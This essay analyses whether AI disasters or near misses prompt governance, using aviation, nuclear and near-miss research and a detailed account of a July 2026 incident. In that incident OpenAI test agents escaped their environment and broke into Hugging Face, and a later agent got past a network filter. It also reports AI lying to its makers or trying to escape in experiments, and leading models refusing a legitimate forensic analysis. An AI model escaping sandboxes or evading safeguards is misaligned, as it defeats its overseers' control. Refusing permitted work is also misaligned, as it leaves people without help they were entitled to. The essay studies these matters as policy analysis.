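The story is invented, so it shows only that a disaster could fail to bring about governance in this way. Real accidents suggest that confusion is common at first but doesn't always last. When a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, much of the early suspicion fell on the airline's maintenance and the pilots' actions, and other airlines kept flying the aircraft. Within days of a second crash, in Ethiopia in March 2019, regulators around the world had grounded it, and investigators later traced both crashes to the same flight-control software. But governments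 had already set up a system of flight recorders, independent investigators and regulators with the power to ground a fleet, and the campaigners say AI lacks such a system.

People also need to trust whoever explains the event. The essay *Warning shots* argues that political groups now live in separate realities, each shaped by its own algorithms, and asks whether societies can still hear a warning as they once did. After a hospital scandal, for example, each group might blame a different culprit.

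Experts can also dismiss warning signs. If Anyone Builds It describes people arguing around 2010 that the world would surely take notice if anyone caught an AI lying to its creators or trying to escape. By August 2025 researchers had seen both in experiments, and the response was "a collective shrug". Each case was easy to dismiss because the behaviour was rare, the scenario was contrived, or the model might have been playing a role. Nobody had agreed beforehand which results would count, so people began arguing about it only after the results were in.

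Real harm has not always been enough either. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used AI models to break into nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions of records. According to *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026), the breach drew far less attention than the July attack on Hugging Face, perhaps because AI companies themselves stressed the importance of the July attack.

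If the campaigners are right, a disaster and the effort to explain the danger each make the other more effective, and the explaining has to come first. Someone who expects a disaster might still do that work differently, for instance by protecting their credibility and avoiding claims that would sound absurd today but reasonable after a disaster.

### How a disaster could make things worse

A disaster could fail to improve governance, and it could also do harm beyond its own casualties. One argument for this is that a good outcome depends on many things being right at once, such as which companies lead, how careful they are, what the laws require, whether researchers take the danger seriously, and how well the great powers get on. A large shock changes some of these unpredictably. Since there are many more wrong arrangements than right ones, the shock is more likely to break something that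 works than to repair something that doesn't.

A toy example shows how much this depends on the starting point. There are ten dials, each with ten positions, only one of which is right. A shock spins one randomly chosen dial to a random position. If eight dials were already right, the shock has a 72 per cent chance of spoiling a good one and a 2 per cent chance of correcting a bad one. If only one was right, the two chances are equal, at 9 per cent each. So the argument should worry people who think things are going fairly well more than pessimists who think almost nothing is right, because the pessimists have much less to lose from a shock.

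The larger weakness is that governments do not respond at random. People who have just seen AI kill someone are more likely to demand limits on it than to demand its abolition of speed limits, so the dials have some tendency to turn the right way. The argument therefore needs particular reasons to expect a bad response, and several are plausible:

- Countries with the most careful developers may pass the strictest rules, which would hand the lead to careless developers elsewhere.
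- A frightened government may take over the technology and build it in secret.
- Fear makes a warning louder without giving anyone a better understanding of the danger, so legislators may hurriedly ban the wrong thing.
- Researchers who resent clumsy rules may turn against safety work in general.

A disaster may also persuade people that AI is powerful and that they need more of it. When the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in 1957, alarmed Americans called for more rocketry. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that a superintelligent system that turned against people would not make a clumsy first attempt that they could survive and learn from, so any disaster that serves as a warning will almost certainly come from a much weaker system. The makers of that system can then use the disaster to argue for going faster. If a terrorist makes a bioweapon with AI, the makers can say that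 the danger was bad people all along and that they must hurry to build AI for defence. If the terrorist had to trick the model into helping, they can say that a cleverer model would have recognised the trick.

Those explanations would be only partly cynical, because a smarter model might really be harder to trick, and this makes them more persuasive. They are also incomplete, since a model's makers may still be unable to control it even if it resists terrorists.

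The same page offers a precedent for the opposite result. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, which terrorists based mainly in Afghanistan had organised, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with them. Some American officials had already wanted to do so and used the attacks to make it happen. In the same way, politicians could use a small disaster caused by a weak system to ban superintelligence, even if the two were only loosely connected. This would need people in several governments who already wanted the ban. Iraq is not an encouraging model, though, and it also shows that people with a worse plan can exploit a disaster if they are better placed.

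Even a government with good intentions needs someone who can explain what went wrong. After a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in 1967, NASA's engineers traced it to a probable cause, damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line. The pure oxygen in the cabin had made the fire far worse. The engineers could redesign the spacecraft because they understood its parts, and six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the Moon succeeded. AI companies cannot yet examine their models this way. When a model misbehaves, they retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, often without learning what caused it. After a disaster, they might face the same political pressure as NASA but know far less about what to change.

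### Why a near miss can lower caution

People often find a near miss reassuring, although it could serve as a warning that hurts no one. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, and employees and contractors of NASA, to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a failure, or a near miss in which luck helped avert failure. Participants judged the manager by the result and gave little weight to luck. They rated the manager of the near miss about as highly as the successful one, and the manager who failed significantly worse.

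A second set of studies looked at what people choose for themselves. In one experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone the same data on failures, and gave one group an extra paragraph about earlier near misses. That group chose a riskier option. The same probability of failure felt less dangerous to them, even if they had not lowered their estimate of it.

The effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the next danger and took fewer precautions. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened countered this and encouraged precautions. The pattern held among people with different levels of expertise, and for decisions about whether to evacuate before a hurricane, whether to take a Caribbean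 cruise in hurricane season, and how to run a deep-water oil rig with a storm approaching. Their earlier research, summarised in Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, found that professional risk experts, like members of the public, behaved less protectively after a near miss.

In *Close encounters*, Dillon explains the difference through memory. Suppose a mudslide misses a house because of where some trees happened to grow. If the owners remember an undamaged house, the next mudslide warning makes them picture safety, and they stay put. If they remember how close the mud came and what it would have done to them, the same warning makes them picture harm, and they leave. They may think a mudslide is equally likely in both cases, but in the second they feel it would be worse.

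Lowering one's guard after a near miss can be rational, because survival is some evidence of resilience, but it is a mistake to ignore what the near miss suggests about how often such events happen. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that an AI system will break out of its test environment this year, and a 20 per cent chance that a break-out would be catastrophic, which makes the overall risk 2 per cent. Then a system breaks out and does little damage. They might reasonably lower the chance that a break-out is catastrophic to, say, 10 per cent, but raise the yearly chance of a break-out to, say, 50 per cent. The overall risk would then be 5 per cent, whereas someone who revised only the chance of catastrophe would put it at 1 per cent.

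People have had the same argument about nuclear weapons for decades. In *Too Close for Comfort*, a study of cases in which countries nearly used nuclear weapons, Lewis and Pelopidas (2014) note that people commonly see the years since 1945 as an era of successful non-use, especially in countries that have the weapons. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* describes an argument in which one side lists the occasions when commanders almost launched, and the other replies that no city has burned since the Second World War, so the list is really a record of safety.

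Applying these findings to AI requires some care. Tinsley and colleagues' definition covers good outcomes that depended on chance but excludes last-minute rescues. If engineers catch an AI system copying itself and shut it down, some of their later confidence is justified. People can also behave differently outside experiments. Dillon cites research on people in South Carolina who evacuated for Hurricane Bertha in 1996, when the storm struck North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the earlier evacuation had only a minor influence on their decisions.

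People also differ in how they interpret near misses. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a ten-question scale, developed with 298 respondents, that measures how much someone tends to see near misses as signs of weakness or strength. The scores helped predict how people responded to a new scenario, so the same AI incident may alarm one minister and reassure another.

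Leaders can, however, influence how people interpret a near miss. According to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, NASA was better at recognising near misses, instead of counting them as successes, when its leaders emphasised safety and the importance of the project. After an AI near miss, the first account often comes from the company responsible, which has an interest in saying that its safeguards worked. An outside investigator could ask what would have happened if the system had been slightly more capable or the staff slightly slower.

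### Whether AI will fail visibly first

The strongest early doubts about warning shots concerned whether they would happen at all. Many writers expected AI to seem fine until shortly before people lost control, because a system able to take over would also be smart enough to hide its intentions until it could succeed.

That now looks less likely. AI systems have turned out to be very good at some tasks and poor at others, so one could be skilled enough to attack its makers without recognizing that the attack would fail. Companies also replace their models often, and a model that expected its successor to have different goals might act early and clumsily instead of waiting. If progress is gradual or stalls for a time, there will be longer periods in which systems can do serious damage but can't yet overpower humanity. The break-outs of summer 2026 fit this view better than the older one.

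As visible failures become more common, some warning is more likely to come in time, but each failure is less surprising. If AI agents escape every few months and do slightly more damage each time, people may get used to it, as they have to data breaches and armed drones. In Ukraine, robots have captured a position without any infantry, and newspapers covered it as defence industry news. A series of small failures could therefore make a larger one less shocking and less likely to prompt action.

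Another reply is that some shocks will be too large for anyone to explain away. A power cut that lasts an afternoon may leave no impression, but people whose electricity fails every week will eventually stop accepting promises of better AI defences. This is probably true when the harm continues and its source is obvious. Size helps much less with the conditions that a pandemic fails to meet, because a larger outbreak does not reveal who made the pathogen and leaves officials less time for treaties. The largest shocks are also the most likely to be irreversible. A useful disaster would therefore have to end the excuses while still being survivable, and nobody can choose its size.

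In one forecasting exercise, participants who were already worried about AI thought a final catastrophe less likely in futures where escalating accidents killed many people or did great damage first. They may have expected societies to learn from the accidents. But if AI fails in stages, it is probably also developing slowly and making visible mistakes, which would make it safer even if nobody learned anything. Causing an accident, or hoping for one, would not turn a dangerous future into one of these safer ones.

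### Whether governments could act without one

Betting on a disaster is unnecessary if governments can be persuaded to act without one. According to one argument, they can, and people who expect them to wait are wrongly comparing AI to factory fires and oil spills. Politicians could wait for those disasters, and for public outrage to force them to act, because their own lives were not at risk. A single AI accident could kill everyone, including politicians, without a smaller accident coming first. Leaders who understood this would treat AI as they treat a possible war with a rival power. On this view, the problem is that leaders have not been paying attention, not that they are stupid or indifferent.

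Nuclear weapons are the most natural test of the argument, but they give it only limited support. Governments understood what an atomic bomb could do before anyone had exploded one, and they responded by building it. Even after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on terms for the nuclear disarmament they both claimed to want. They did not sign a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground until 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis had brought them close to war. Fear for their own survival made leaders take the weapons seriously, but for years it also gave them a reason to want more.

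Knowing that an AI catastrophe could kill them too may make leaders want an agreement without enabling them to reach one. Some heads of AI companies have said that the danger is large, and they would die in a catastrophe with everyone else, yet they keep racing because none will stop first. Rival governments could end up in the same position.

Governments have reached agreements without a disaster. Drollette (2023), in *Near-misses, close calls, and early warning*, calls the Montreal Protocol perhaps the best example of a near miss that the world managed well. The protocol, which took effect in 1989, banned the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Scientists had found the hole in the ozone layer, and governments acted on what it would do if it grew, without mass deaths to persuade them. The case was easier than AI in one important way, because the manufacturers could develop other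 chemicals to sell, whereas an AI company has no obvious substitute for a more capable model.

Concern about AI could also grow without mass death, since the public sometimes becomes furious about much less. People who lose their jobs to AI may want limits on it whatever they think about extinction, and smaller incidents and public statements by scientists have already drawn attention to the subject. But such pressure might come too slowly, or lead to employment laws that don't address the larger danger.

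The main objection is that most people come to beliefs like these when something visceral happens to them, not by reasoning. They find it harder to learn from history, and harder still to learn from abstract predictions. If so, telling a minister that AI could kill him will have little effect, even if the argument is sound.

But people can have a visceral experience without a real disaster. In November 1983 about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and President Reagan wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed". Four years later he signed a treaty that eliminated a class of nuclear missiles. The film was at most one influence among many on that decision, and AI scenarios may not work as well. Still, participants in the near-miss research mostly read about storms and failures they had not lived through, and a description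 of how close the harm had come was enough to make them more careful.

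## What followed the Hugging Face attack of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into another company, Hugging Face. Nobody reported any deaths, and many people called the attack a warning shot.

The response over the next four months is the closest thing so far to a test of whether warning shots lead to governance. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own agents were responsible, so people did not have to spend months arguing about whether AI was the cause, as they might after a pandemic.

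| Date in 2026 | Step | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Two members of Congress introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | Bill, still in committee in late November |
| 28 July | Employees of AI companies publish the letter "Pacing the Frontier" | None |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some of its training | Voluntary |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier* | None |
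| 25 September | The United States and China announce an incident channel and a dialogue | A commitment to talk |
| 29 September | President Trump and six companies sign a White House accord | Voluntary |
| 19 November | Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agree that humans should take part in major military decisions | Unwritten |

By the start of December, none of these steps had become a binding agreement or a federal law. Some might have happened without the attack, because the people behind them had begun work earlier.

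### What the companies did

More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated AI development means using AI to build better AI. According to *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, a roundup by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, the signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and five of Anthropic's seven co-founders. Amodei's name appeared soon after publication. Altman had not signed when Alexander wrote, although OpenAI's official account seemed to endorse the letter.

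The letter came out a week after OpenAI's disclosure. The attack probably made employees readier to sign and companies readier to approve, but it is less likely to be the reason the letter exists. The signatories were asking about AI that builds AI, whereas the attack was a break-in. Campaigners had already been working towards something similar, and protesters had marched on the companies' headquarters to demand that chief executives promise to pause if everyone else did. A week would be a short time to collect 1,000 names from rival firms, so the organisers may well have started before 21 July.

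Shakeel Hashim, who edits the AI publication Transformer, thinks the letter's main purpose was to let each company know that the others might be willing to stop. If all the American companies were willing to stop together, the US government could hold them to it through regulation. It could not do the same with Chinese companies, and Hashim points out that nobody outside China knows whether they see the risk the same way. A public letter could therefore shorten this war of attrition among American companies without shortening the international one.

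OpenAI's first training pause is the clearest effect of the attack. In an interview at about the time of the letter, Altman said the company had paused training after the attack, which he called the first security incident he had felt "viscerally". He did not say which models he meant. According to Axios, OpenAI announced in August that it had paused for two weeks the kind of training that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. As Alexander notes, a pause like this can delay a company's products and reduce its profits. OpenAI had a second reason for caution, because it was preparing a new model, GPT-6 Astra, and had said on 7 August that it could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability.

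A separate incident caused OpenAI's later pause. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would halt other training and tool use for its most capable models. The July attack had made the company more careful, but not enough to prevent another escape.

Amodei's September essay is harder to attribute to the attack. He may have written it partly in response, but he also wrote that AI systems were starting to help improve their successors "across the industry", which would have given him a reason to want a slower pace even without the attack. Of the three measures he proposed, Anthropic committed unilaterally only to admitting outside evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. The other two, industry coordination and international cooperation, depend on others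 agreeing.

Seventeen days later, Trump signed the White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, in which the companies agreed to internal controls and outside auditors. According to the Associated Press, Trump described this as a way for the firms to "self-police". Anthropic and OpenAI had already offered to give outsiders access, so the accord added little new for them. It came after the attack, the September escape and Amodei's essay, and it is not known which of these influenced it most.

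### What the United States and China did

The White House announced on 25 September that Trump and Xi had agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents and on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", the administration's name for talks on advanced AI. The dialogue was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

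The two governments would probably have talked about AI in September anyway. When Hashim wrote about the letter in late July, he already expected US-China talks on AI to start that month, and Trump and Xi had held a summit in Beijing in May. The attack may have influenced what the governments discussed. Before the September summit, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that officials had discussed a formal way to communicate about risks, including agents that behave uncontrollably and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق* (2026). What attacked Hugging Face could fairly be described as uncontrolled agents, but officials had other reasons to worry about such agents by then.

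The White House did not say how the channel would work, which agencies would run it or what kinds of incident would require its use. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* differed on which incidents would qualify. Paul Triolo, a consultant who specialises in Chinese technology policy, thought one likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country, which would cover the Hugging Face attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital, which might leave the Hugging Face attack out.

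Triolo also said that before either government can use the channel, each needs domestic rules that make large AI companies report serious incidents, because it cannot pass on warnings it hasn't received. The two governments must then agree on a threshold, and they would probably need technical staff to handle the reports.

The presidents next met on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Pacific economies. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said the meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). It is unclear whether officials held a separate session of the dialogue by the deadline or whether the presidents' conversation took its place.

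Bessent announced afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that none of the written statements released after the talks included this. China's foreign ministry said only that the two countries should guard against the risks of AI and keep it under human control. Joe Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 to keep decisions about using nuclear weapons in human hands, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The new understanding covers more operations. There is little reason to think that the July attack led to it, because it concerns how armies use AI and the attack happened in a company's test.

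Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi would also set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details, and KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) describes the trip as producing mostly agreements to keep talking. Even so, his tone had changed since September, when he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

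The July attack is only one possible explanation for the change, and events in November were closer to it in time. That month a series of technology failures disrupted American banking, stopped air travel nationwide and affected more than 18,000 flights. According to The Times of Israel's *White House cyber director fired after national tech outages* (2026), experts thought the likely cause was companies rushing to fix weaknesses that AI tools had helped them find, while the top US intelligence official blamed maintenance and technical changes and denied a coordinated attack. Trump removed his national cyber director within days. His party had also just lost both chambers of Congress.

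The US government imposed one legally binding rule on AI technology in November. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese developers' ability to rent advanced chips through data centres abroad. The rule protects America's lead but doesn't limit American models, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to it. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, had argued after the September summit that its limited results might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow. Little that happened in Shenzhen is evidence against his view, though Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

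### What Congress did

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would require the companies behind the most expensive AI systems to keep the ability to shut them down and to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or a shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

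Yet the bill might not apply to a repeat of the attack. It covers systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave). OpenAI's agents began their attack inside a test, and one of the models involved was unreleased. Two days is also very little time to write a bill with cost thresholds, deadlines and a schedule of fines. Its drafters had probably written much of it earlier with a different kind of incident in mind, and the attack was a good moment to introduce it.

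The other main proposal, the FRONTIER Act, grew out of a draft that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had published on 4 June, before the attack. That draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, as reported in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By late July the two had a version that would require developers to publish the case for their systems' safety, report critical incidents and undergo audits. Alexander welcomed it in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* but warned that it might be too soon to credit the attack. Obernolte and Trahan had been revising their proposals in response to critics for some time.

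The attack did not lead Congress to pass any AI bill quickly. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In November, Trahan outlined a version of the FRONTIER Act that would leave stricter state laws in force. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Obernolte had not signed on to her changes, and she might go ahead without him. Lieu still hoped to pass his own bill before the outgoing Congress ended.

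The US government had begun to act before July. In the spring, officials had to respond to Mythos, an Anthropic model that had shown it could carry out cyberattacks, and a June executive order was meant to give the government more visibility into models before their release. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* mentions both. Some of what looks like a response to the attack may therefore be a response to Mythos that took a few months to develop.

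### How people read the attack

The economist Tyler Cowen concluded from the attack that the danger was less bad than people had feared. Alexander replied by comparing the attack to a mild cough that is the first symptom you notice after a diagnosis of early-stage cancer, a first bomb that hits an empty part of a ship after warnings that Japan may attack Pearl Harbor, and light rain from the outermost cloud of a predicted hurricane. In each case, the first sign confirms that the danger is real, but you would be foolish to conclude that the rest will be mild too.

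Their disagreement depends on how often a serious danger would begin with a harmless incident. Suppose someone thinks rogue AI is equally likely to prove a nuisance or a grave threat, and that the first incident would be harmless 95 per cent of the time if it is a nuisance and 80 per cent of the time if it is a grave threat. A harmless first incident should then raise their confidence that it is a nuisance from 50 per cent to only 54. If a grave threat would start harmlessly just 20 per cent of the time, their confidence should rise to 83 per cent. Cowen's conclusion requires a figure of around 20 per cent for grave threats, while Alexander's analogies all suggest one of around 80.

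The analogies assume part of what they are meant to show. Doctors know that tumours grow because they have seen many of them, but nobody has watched a series of rogue AI systems develop from beginning to end. In place of that experience, Alexander relies on the steady improvement of AI since 2017. This improvement makes future agents more capable of harm, though defenders will also have better tools.

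Alexander still has the better argument. In his account, no defence stopped the agents, which got everything they were looking for from Hugging Face and then went back to their test. They did little damage because they were only looking for answers, so we learn little from the outcome about what equally capable agents would do if damage helped them reach their goal. It is some comfort that they did not break things for no reason, but a person could accept that and lower their estimate of the danger only slightly.

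Other commentators saw only an engineering failure. Alexander lists several facts that support this view. The agents were taking a test of hacking skill, OpenAI had switched off some of the usual guardrails for it, and some experts suspect that the company built the test environment badly. He answers that people who worry about AI have always expected failures like this, in which a system pursues its assigned task in ways its makers never intended.

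Both descriptions can be true, since Chernobyl was also an engineering failure, but they suggest different remedies. If the fault lay in one badly built test, OpenAI can fix it without government help. If capable agents tend to break rules whenever this helps them finish a task, a stronger test environment will work only until a more capable agent arrives. The September escape makes the first explanation harder to defend, because it happened in a different setting at a company that was already on its guard. The people who predicted the event also expect worse to follow, so it would be odd to find its predictability reassuring.

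Although the AI attack was harmless, Hugging Face responded by calling for more AI, which suited its business. Its investigators had tried to use the leading closed models to analyse the attack, but the models refused, apparently because the request looked like an attempt at hacking. The investigators then used a Chinese model that anyone can download. Clement Delangue, the chief executive, shared commentary that praised the model's "heroic stand", and he called for $100 million to help build better defences with AI. Alexander points out that the model only examined the records afterwards and did not identify the culprit.

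The attack seems to have had its strongest effect on people who already understood the argument. Alexander finds Altman's surprise baffling, because Altman had read the literature on AI risk and should have expected something like it. Alexander suspects that most people cannot accept an obvious problem until it happens. This fits the campaigners' view that a disaster moves people who already know what it would mean, but Altman is hardly a typical case, since his own company caused the attack.

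### What one harmless incident can show

The attack shows that a warning shot without casualties can lead a company to pause part of its work at its own expense. It does not show whether a deadlier attack would bring a treaty. People waiting for a disaster have something much worse in mind, so they can fairly say that their forecast has not been tested. If governments had signed a binding agreement after an attack that hurt nobody, that would have been strong evidence that no disaster is necessary. Their failure to sign one within four months is much weaker evidence that a disaster is necessary, since the test-ban treaty took about nine months even after the Cuban missile crisis, which had frightened leaders far more.

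The attack's effect is also hard to separate from those of Mythos, the later escapes, the election and the November failures, which all pushed in roughly the same direction. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that 56 per cent of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, and that voters passed more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centres. But the poll question combined AI with data centres, which many communities oppose because of noise and pollution. To measure the attack's effect on public opinion, pollsters would have to ask similar samples the same question about AI safety shortly before and after it. The exit poll does suggest that a daily nuisance can influence more votes than an attack people only read about.

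Some people had prepared for an event like this. Obernolte and Trahan had a bill to revise, and Lieu and Moran had one ready almost at once. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had written a plan for an international slowdown, with a supplement on how countries could verify each other's compliance. Alexander's readers could use a template to write to their representatives. This fits the idea that effort and disaster are complements, since the attack gave people with drafts a better chance to use them. It does not prove the idea, because existing plans would have come out before new ones even if the attack had made no difference.

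There had been much less preparation for an agreement between states. "Pacing the Frontier" asked for help in developing the necessary tools, so they were presumably not ready. Hashim found only a little work on treaty design, and he thought that checking compliance was technically possible but would take more engineering. If a disaster in July had persuaded Washington and Beijing to limit the training of new models, their negotiators would first have had to work out how each side could tell whether the other was cheating.

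Governments were no better prepared to learn what had happened. Hugging Face reported the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI seems to have realised only several days later that its own agents were responsible. Alexander wonders whether OpenAI came forward because it expected law enforcement to find out, and how many similar incidents remain undisclosed. In November more than two dozen members of the House formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. They plan to use their contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to work out the cause when an AI system malfunctions. As Lau and colleagues describe it, the caucus would inform Congress's response but would still depend on what those contacts chose to tell it.

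## The argument that an early accident is better than a late one

Nobody died in the attack on Hugging Face. But anyone who is sure that a deadly AI accident is coming could conclude that it had better come soon, while AI is still fairly weak. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) make an argument of this kind in *AI Safety*. They assume that AI threatens humanity's existence and argue that, in that case, efforts to make it safer may increase the danger.

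### The doomed rock climber

Suppose you are watching a rock climber who you are certain will fall before she reaches the top. She is four feet off the ground and asks you for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall. A fall from four feet would break a few bones and a fall from much higher would kill her, so you should not give her the chalk.

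Cappelen and colleagues think that the development of AI may have the same structure. Their argument has four premises:

1. AI will certainly fail at some point.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. If we provide safety measures, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. If we expect an action to make things worse, we should not take it.

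It follows that we should not provide the safety measures.

They define a failure as an event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths, so the escapes of summer 2026 do not count. They say other definitions would also work but that the choice is delicate. The first failure would already have happened if a chatbot's wrong answer counted, and a late failure would be no worse than an early one if only human extinction counted.

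The argument still works if some late accidents do less harm than early ones, as long as late accidents are worse on average. It doesn't apply to safety in general, because most precautions, such as locking your door, don't make the thing they guard against more dangerous. Maintenance checklists may have helped airlines move to larger aircraft, whose crashes kill more people, but the benefits of air travel outweigh that harm.

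Cappelen and colleagues present the argument as a puzzle. Its reasoning looks sound but its conclusion looks absurd, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to decide which premise to reject. They find it "somewhat disturbing" that the argument survives the three replies they consider.

### Optimism, mitigation and holism

An optimist denies that failure is certain. But safety measures that make accidents rarer also delay them until AI is more powerful, so safety has to improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that it will.

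The paper calls one of these *bottlenecking*. Every safety measure depends on something fallible, such as a programmer, a regulator or a switch that cuts the power, and this limits how reliable the measure can be. Another is the *perfection barrier*, which is that preventing every disaster takes great precision, while causing one does not. A bullseye that covers a tenth of a dartboard can be more than ten times as hard to hit as the board itself, and the central tenth of the bullseye can be more than ten times harder again. If more powerful AI helped to make AI safe, its power to protect and its power to harm would grow together, and harm would sometimes be ahead, which the paper calls *equilibrium fluctuation*. Protection may usually be stronger, but the first time it isn't there will be a disaster, and the later that happens, the greater the disaster will be.

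These points make failure likely if companies go on building more powerful systems indefinitely, but not certain over a shorter period. With a 1 per cent chance of failure each year, the chance of at least one failure is 63 per cent over a century but under 10 per cent over a decade. How likely failure is therefore depends on how long companies continue, and governments could have some influence over that.

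Someone who favours *mitigation* accepts that the climber will fall but puts a net or cushions under her, so that a later fall need not be worse than an early one. Cappelen and colleagues see the same three obstacles to mitigation. Anyone can make a ripple in a pond with a stone, but cancelling the ripple would take extraordinarily fine control, and nobody can bring back the dead.

They also argue that mitigation could do harm by spreading out the possible dates of the first failure. Suppose the damage from a failure equals the square of the number of years until it happens. A failure in year 10 would do 100 units of damage. If mitigation made the failure equally likely in year 5 or year 15, the average date would still be year 10, but the average damage would rise to (25 + 225) / 2 = 125 units.

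This example leaves out mitigation's purpose, which is to reduce the damage whenever the failure comes. If mitigation also cut the damage by 30 per cent, the average would be 87.5, which is better than with no mitigation. The paper makes a similar concession about measures that both prevent failures and soften them. Handles on the cliff would let the climber get higher, but she could also grab one on the way down, so they might be a good idea overall. A reliable means of shutting down an AI system, which the AI Kill Switch Act would require of some companies, may also both prevent failures and soften them.

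*Holists* think we should judge safety measures by their effect on the whole future, not just on the first failure. Some holists hope that a more serious first accident will teach people more. Cappelen and colleagues, who compare safety measures to a climber's chalk, reply that if chalk is a bad idea on one climb, it is a bad idea on every later climb. Other holists think the benefits of AI would outweigh even a final catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues find this too speculative, since an AI that could cure cancer might also be able to create a horrific virus.

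In the most useful holist example, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. You can save only the village. If you do, the first attack will kill 30,000 people instead of 2,000, so someone who cared only about keeping the first attack small would let the villagers die. That would plainly be wrong, because the town and the city are doomed either way. Similarly, if AI will destroy humanity whatever we do, we should still prevent smaller accidents before then.

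Cappelen and colleagues agree about the village but doubt that AI is a parallel case. With AI, the final catastrophe is not certain, since a superintelligent system might ignore us as we ignore ants. Losing the village might save the town, if the townspeople responded by taking precautions. And if AI seemed safe, it might attract more funding, which could bring the catastrophe sooner. They conclude that safety measures would have complicated effects in such a case.

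### What an early accident has to change

The climber's early fall saves her life only because her broken bones keep her from starting the climb again. An early AI accident might not end the activity that caused it. Suppose that an early accident would kill 10,000 people, a later one would kill a million, and a safety measure would prevent only the early one.

| Effect of the early accident on AI development | Expected deaths without the safety measure | Expected deaths with it |
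|---|---|---|
| Always ends it | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Ends it one time in ten | 910,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Changes nothing | 1,010,000 | 1,000,000 |

If the early accident changes nothing, the safety measure saves 10,000 lives even though it makes the first accident a hundred times worse. In that case, a more powerful first failure does not mean a worse world. With these numbers, the early accident would need at least a 1 per cent chance of ending development to be better than the safety measure.

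An accident could also lead companies to improve their safety measures and continue developing AI. By the reasoning of the climber argument, these improvements would act like more chalk, making the next failure later and more harmful. When Cappelen and colleagues suggest that losing the village might save the town, they rely on people learning to take precautions, and they distrust that kind of lesson about AI. So anyone who accepts all four premises should welcome an early accident only if it would stop AI development or keep AI's capabilities low. OpenAI's two-week pause after the July attack did neither, because the company then went back to building more powerful models.

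### A pause is not chalk

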